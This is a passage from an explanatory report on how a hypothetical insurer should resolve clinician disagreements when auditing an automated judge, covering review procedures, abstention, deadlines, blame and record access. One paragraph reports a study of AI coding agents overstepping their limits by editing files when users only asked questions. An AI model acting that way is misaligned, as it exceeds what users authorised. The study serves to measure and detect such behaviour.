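If nearly everyone misses faults in scanned letters, the scans may be hard to read on screen. If catch rates fall late in the afternoon, reviewers may need fewer cases. The insurer should set a minimum catch rate in advance, perhaps 70% for faults that could lead to a wrongful refusal. If the team stays below that even with more time and better access to the sources, the insurer should stop using the judge for those decisions.

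## Recording how disagreements are settled, and letting reviewers decline to decide

Two careful clinicians with the same file and enough time will still sometimes disagree. Each month the hypothetical insurer gives 360 cases to a second reader. If the two readers differ on 15% of them, 54 patients have requests that one clinician would approve and the other would refuse. The insurer needs to give each patient a single answer and record how it reached that answer.

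### From two readings to one decision

1. Two clinicians read the file separately. Neither sees the other's conclusion or the automated judge's verdict. Each writes down an outcome, the reasons for it and the passages that support it.
2. Software compares the outcomes and the reasons. If both match, the decision stands. If the clinicians refuse for different reasons, the case continues, because the patient needs to know which reason to contest.
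3. If a missing document could settle the matter, the insurer requests it and shows it to both clinicians. They may change their conclusions, but the original ones stay in the record.
4. A third clinician reads the file and writes a conclusion, then sees the two earlier ones in random order, without names or job titles. She decides the case, and can choose an outcome that neither colleague proposed.
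5. The first two clinicians see the decision and can add a dissent before the record closes.

The same steps apply when a clinician doing a random check would refuse a request that the software has accepted.

Physicians at the Mayo Clinic settled disagreements by discussing them, which is quicker and may reveal a fact one of them missed. But a junior doctor may give way to a senior one without being persuaded. Hiding the names from the third reader reduces that pressure, although in a team of nine the reader may recognise a colleague's writing. A standard form with short answers makes this less likely.

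He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, used a larger version of this procedure to label data for a system that screens requests to AI assistants. Annotators looked at each request, any attached images and a set of safety rules, then chose whether the assistant should help, help with a warning, ask for more information or refuse. They judged assistants' draft answers similarly.

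Two of five annotators labelled each case independently, without AI help, and a language model labelled it separately. If the three labels did not all match, a sixth annotator and another model each proposed an answer. The three annotators who had not yet labelled the case then voted on the two proposals, without knowing who or what had written them.

| First labels | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
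| Both people and the model agreed | 22,855 | 82.2% |
| The people agreed, but the model differed | 932 | 3.4% |
| The people disagreed | 4,032 | 14.5% |

Of the 4,032 disagreements between human annotators, 1,468 were between helping normally and adding a warning, the most common kind, and only 82 were between helping normally and refusing. The annotators agreed more often on whether the relevant evidence was available (91.4%) than on whether there was a risk (84.8%). Many of their disputes were therefore probably about how much caution the evidence called for. If the insurer offers its clinicians only "approve" and "refuse", it will turn such differences of degree into direct conflicts. It should also let them approve part of a request or ask for a specific document.

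Voting does not help the insurer if both proposals are wrong, and it takes longer than using a single third reader. At 15 minutes per reading, a human proposal and three votes on each of the 54 disputed cases would take 54 hours, compared with 13.5 hours for a third reader. The nine reviewers have no spare hours, so even adding a third reader would require extra staff time. The insurer could keep the vote for disputes with the most at stake, such as those over surgery.

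### One completed record

A good record lets someone who was not involved tell whether the readers disagreed about the facts or about the rule. He, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to hoist a crate with a worn lifting sling. The record includes the location of the torn fibres in the photograph, the condition that follows (no lifting until a competent person has assessed the sling) and the safety rule that applies. The insurer also has to record who reached which conclusion, and when.

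Suppose two clinicians read the earlier case in which a doctor's letter and a physiotherapist's discharge note conflict, and the patient turns out to have continued her treatment at a hospital:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the patient complete six weeks of physiotherapy before the request of 6 May for a spinal scan? |
| Reason for review | The letter and the discharge note conflict, and the automated judge's verdict depended on their order |
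| Sources both readers saw | The request; the doctor's letter of 4 May; the discharge note of 20 April; the policy clause in force on 6 May |
| Reader 1, first verdict, 7 May | Approve. The doctor describes a completed six-week course that did not help. |
| Reader 2, first verdict, 7 May | Refuse. The physiotherapist recorded only two sessions, on 9 and 16 March. |
| New evidence, 8 May | A hospital attendance log with sessions on 31 March and 7, 14 and 28 April |
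| Changes | Reader 1: none. Reader 2: still refuse, but now because the patient missed two weeks. |
| Third reader's decision, 11 May | Approve. The patient attended physiotherapy in six separate weeks. |
| Rule applied | The clause requires six weeks of physiotherapy and does not require the weeks to be consecutive |
| Dissent | Reader 2: a course with two gaps is not six weeks of treatment |
| Follow-up | The policy team will clarify the clause by 1 June; until then, reviewers follow this decision |
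| Notice | The insurer told the patient and her doctor on 11 May |

The record has to keep each reader's first verdict, even after she changes her mind. If Reader 2 had overwritten hers, the record would show only a dispute about missed weeks, and nobody could see that the original file had led a clinician to refuse for a reason that turned out to be wrong. Recording the rule means the next patient with a gap in her treatment gets the same answer. The policy team learns from the dissent that the clause is unclear, and clarifying it becomes more urgent if others write similar dissents.

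Corrections should appear as dated additions. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool that takes a similar approach, built for a test of whether AI advice is faithful to the user's religion. Experts check the test scenarios, the guidance for the automated judges and some of the judges' verdicts. The tool saves successive drafts and locks a review once the expert submits it, and any resulting corrections become separate, credited revisions. After an expert corrected the Judaism material, the researchers ran the judges again and found that average scores changed by less than they would from repeating the judging alone. An insurer with similar records could check how many past decisions a corrected rule would change.

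### Error or information

Researchers who collect human labels have often treated disagreement as noise and removed it by taking a majority vote or an average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). For each of 500 pairs of sentences, they asked 50 people how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

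For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single bell curve, which would fit if there were one true answer and people missed it by varying amounts. The other could have several curves, which would fit if groups of people had settled on different answers. For most pairs, the extra curves made no difference. Where they did, the model with several curves nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better, so the split was a stable feature of the sentences rather than an accident of who answered.

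Barbara Plank's 2022 paper, cited in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), calls disagreement among annotators "human label variation" and puts "problem" in quotation marks in its title. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that disagreement can reflect several valid readings of an ambiguous text, and that researchers should identify the ambiguity as well as count the votes.

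These findings don't apply directly to the insurer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately gave their raters brief instructions, because they wanted to know how people interpret language without detailed guidance. The insurer's clinicians have training, a full file and a written policy, which should remove some disagreements.

People can also keep disagreeing when only one answer is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task where this happened, even though usually just one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to people's difficulty in imagining a different scenario. Keeping every answer as a valid perspective would have preserved mistakes, but the disagreement still showed how hard the task was, which would have been hidden if it had been dismissed as noise.

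It is therefore more useful to ask why people disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the reasons into three groups, each of which needs a different response at the insurer:

- Uncertain meaning. A doctor writes that the patient "finished physio", which could mean that she completed the course or that she gave up. The insurer asks the doctor.
- Incomplete guidelines. The policy does not state whether the six weeks have to be consecutive. The policy team decides, and reviewers apply its answer to everyone.
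- Annotator behaviour. A clinician misses a page or misreads the policy. The third reader corrects the result and tells her what she missed.

It can be hard to tell a gap in a rule from a mistake in applying it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether AI coding agents do more than users ask. One automated judge looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked a question. A person reviewed ten of the same cases without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with it on three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the person did not think counted. Under the rubric, any edit counted, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts and concluded that the person had misread the rubric.

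They were right to apply the rule as written, since an unstated exception would have changed what they were measuring. But three identical objections out of ten are a good reason to ask whether the rule is sensible. The insurer should do the same with Reader 2's dissent, and apply any new rule openly to later cases instead of quietly reinterpreting the old one.

Researchers can also leave disputed questions out of a test. Kadous and colleagues first judged all Protestant scenarios by one guide and found that the scores mostly reflected which denomination the guide resembled. For 50 pastoral questions, they then compared answers based on the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The concrete advice was the same on 78% of the questions, differed only in emphasis on 6% and conflicted on 16%. They built the new test from questions on which the traditions gave the same advice, and its guide refers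 users with disputed questions to their own church.

The insurer has to either pay for a scan or refuse it for each of the 54 disputed patients, so it can't exclude them or average their clinicians' views. It also has to keep the disagreement in the record. When it measures the automated judge, it should report the 306 agreed cases and the 54 disputed ones separately. If the judge's verdict matched Reader 2's in a case like this one, that would be weaker evidence of a fault than a verdict that both clinicians rejected.

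### Permission to abstain

A clinician who must always choose "approve" or "refuse" will sometimes have to guess, and the record will make her guess look like a judgment. She should be able to abstain on any of four grounds:

| Ground | Example | Where the case goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The physiotherapy notes are unreadable | The insurer asks the clinic for the notes, then returns the case to the same clinician |
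| Lack of expertise | The request depends on an unfamiliar genetic test | A colleague with suitable training, or an outside specialist |
| Conflict of interest | She recognises the patient as a neighbour | A clinician with no connection to the patient; the first loses access to the file |
| Distress | The file describes the death of a child | Another clinician, with no explanation required |

A clinician who declines a case because of missing evidence or lack of expertise should name the document or skill the case needs. For the other two reasons, the record should show only that the insurer reassigned the case, because a code for "distress" would create a permanent note about an employee's health. The next clinician shouldn't see the first clinician's notes, so that the new reading is independent.

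When a rule is unclear, the reader should state what she would decide under each interpretation and send the question to the policy team. The lack of clarity is not a good reason to abstain, because another clinician would face the same rule.

#### How often people use the option

In the studies that let people decline to decide, they seldom did. The person who checked Lim and Neo's judges chose "can't tell" in two of 30 cases, both times because the transcript did not contain enough evidence. In the Los Angeles study of default judgments, only 11 of 8,400 labels were "unclear". This could mean that the files were clear or that reviewers felt they ought to give an answer.

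How researchers count abstentions affects the results. Lim and Neo left out the two "can't tell" cases, so the person agreed with the judges in 25 of 28 cases, or 89%. The figure would have been 83% if both had been disagreements and 90% if both had been agreements. Leaving them out was reasonable, and much better than counting them as cases where the agent had behaved well, but the insurer should always report the number of abstentions beside the agreement rate.

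The option to abstain is useless if reviewers choose it too often. He, Cheng and colleagues let models answer "uncertain" about whether a combination of image and request was risky. On 480 items to which people had given a definite answer, a small model without special training chose "uncertain" 389 times (81%), and a larger one 347 times (72%). Clinicians are unlikely to abstain that often, but even a 5% rate would mean 198 abstentions in the insurer's 3,960 monthly readings. Repeating those 198 readings would take almost 50 hours, nearly half of one reviewer's month.

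#### Preventing penalties and overuse

An organisation can penalise reviewers for abstaining without meaning to. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski let raters tick a box if a sentence did not make sense, and later removed anyone with fewer than 15 usable ratings. A rater who did one batch of 20 pairs and ticked the box for six of them would have been removed. The exclusion made statistical sense, and including these raters did not change the main findings. But if the insurer paid clinicians per decision, a clinician who spent 12 minutes finding that a vital document was missing would earn nothing for that time. The insurer should count it as normal work and leave abstentions out of speed and performance ratings.

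The insurer can test whether clinicians abstain when they should by giving them 40 similar test files, 20 of which are missing the document needed to decide the case. If the clinicians decide most of the incomplete files anyway, they probably feel pressure to answer. If they abstain on many of the complete files, they may need training, more time or clearer rules.

The shared cases can also reveal overuse of abstention. If a clinician abstains on 12 of her 80 shared cases for lack of evidence, and her partners confidently decide 11 of them from the same files, someone should go through a few with her. She may be avoiding hard cases, or she may have noticed gaps that her colleagues ignored. A quota on abstentions would not distinguish between these, and it would force her to guess once she reached it.

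### What happens to the patient in the meantime

An abstention should not count as a refusal. He, Cheng and colleagues included the same point in the safety rules they gave their annotators: "Do not convert uncertainty into an automatic refusal." While the case is open, the insurer should keep paying for treatment already under way. It should tell the patient and her doctor what is still missing, who has to supply it and when they will get an answer. If waiting could harm her, the case should go to the front of the queue.

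The procedure has to fit within the legal deadline. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have normally had seven days to answer a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. If a plan misses the deadline, the patient can appeal as if the plan had refused the request. In the example record, the insurer took five days, including one for the hospital log and two for a weekend.

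If the clinicians are still divided at the deadline and at least one with suitable expertise would approve, the insurer should approve. At $1,000 for each wrong approval, five such cases a month would cost it at most $5,000. When the treatment could seriously harm the patient, as an unnecessary operation could, the insurer should bring in an outside specialist well before the deadline instead of relying on this default.

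If clinicians cannot decide because a document never arrived, the insurer may have to refuse. The refusal letter should say that the clinic did not send its physiotherapy notes, not that the patient failed to complete physiotherapy. When the notes arrive, the insurer should reopen the case without making the patient apply again.

Other fields need different defaults. An employer should keep a worker in the job and on full pay while reviewers disagree about a dismissal, unless the worker could endanger someone. A lender can hold the application open at the quoted rate. When someone's safety is at risk, the cautious option should apply until the doubt is resolved, so a patient with chest pain gets urgent care even if one reviewer thinks it unnecessary.

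### Who takes the blame

Suppose an insurer gives a clinician four minutes per case and software that highlights the doctor's letter but not the discharge note. She misses the note, and the mistake harms a patient. She is easy to blame because her name is on the decision, although the insurer chose the workload and the software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person acting as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

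Elish's main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known about a recurring fault in the pipes and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

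Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that an inquiry focused on their mistakes leaves out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

She sees a similar risk in self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

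*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how organisations and lawmakers create such jobs through the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old phrase for dividing up work, "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly and add a person to compensate. But people and machines working together have their own problems, such as automation bias, so the combination may not have the strengths of both.

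Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might have, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable. They recommend that regulators specify the role and regulate the whole system around the person. The insurer can apply this to its own job descriptions. If clinicians are there to catch errors, the insurer should give them enough time, the original documents and the power to disagree. If it mainly wants someone to hold accountable, it should name the executive who sets the workload and has the power to stop using the judge.

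After a serious mistake, the insurer should find out what the clinician could see, how long she had and whether she had reported a problem. It can then give the file to her eight colleagues as a planted test, with the same screen and time limit. If five of them also miss the discharge note, the insurer should change the screen or the workload. If all eight find it, the insurer should look more closely at how she reviewed the file.

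Protecting reviewers from unfair blame could make some of them careless, so they should still be held responsible for what they control, such as signing a refusal without opening the file or hiding a conflict of interest. For honest mistakes, the insurer should compensate the patient and pay the reviewing clinician's legal costs. The insurer cannot protect her from a medical licensing board, so she needs access to the records of her own reviews even after she leaves the job.

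### Records that protect reviewers without spying on them

A log showing that the clinician opened the discharge note, asked for the hospital's records and warned her manager about the workload could save her career. But her manager could also use the log to rank the team by minutes per case or find out who disagrees with the automated judge most often. Reviewers who expect this may stop writing down their doubts, so the records will no longer show where the insurer's rules or files are unclear.

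Access should therefore depend on what each person needs to do:

| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Patient and her doctor | The decision, reasons, sources, rule and any dissent, with the reviewers' specialties |
| Third reader | The full file and both conclusions, without names |
| Reviewer | Everything about her own reviews |
| Manager | Workloads and team results; individual results only from several months of shared cases |
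| Appeals or quality officer | The full case record, with names if there is a question of misconduct or conflict of interest |
| Company that supplies the judge | Corrected examples, without the names of patients or reviewers |

A patient who is denied a scan has a good reason to appeal if one clinician would have approved it. The insurer can give her the dissenting argument without the clinician's name, though it may not want to, because she is more likely to appeal if she learns of the dissent.

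The insurer cannot promise reviewers complete anonymity. *FaithfulBench* names its expert reviewers and describes their qualifications, which helps readers decide whether to trust the material. A clinician who refuses treatment to individual patients has more reason to fear harassment, so identifying reviewers only by a code and specialty is a better default. The law sometimes requires more disclosure. US employer health plans must provide for identifying the medical experts they consulted about a refused claim. In a 2023 case against a Finnish bank, the EU Court of Justice held that customers can find out when and why staff looked at their data, but generally cannot get the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights. The insurer should explain these limits on anonymity to reviewers before they start.

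The decision record, including the list of documents each reader opened, should be kept for as long as anyone can appeal, sue or complain about the reviewer. The law may also set a minimum, such as ten years for Medicare Advantage plans. Unsubmitted drafts can be deleted once the case closes, so that clinicians feel free to write down tentative thoughts. There is no good reason to collect keystrokes, mouse movements or webcam images, since none of them shows whether a reviewer understood the evidence.

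Removing names may not hide who people are in a team of nine. If only one clinician reviews genetic tests, the team's error rate on those tests is her own. The insurer should circulate results only for groups of at least five reviewers. When it publishes research, it should keep individual reviewers' labels private, as Xu did in the study of one-sided verdicts.
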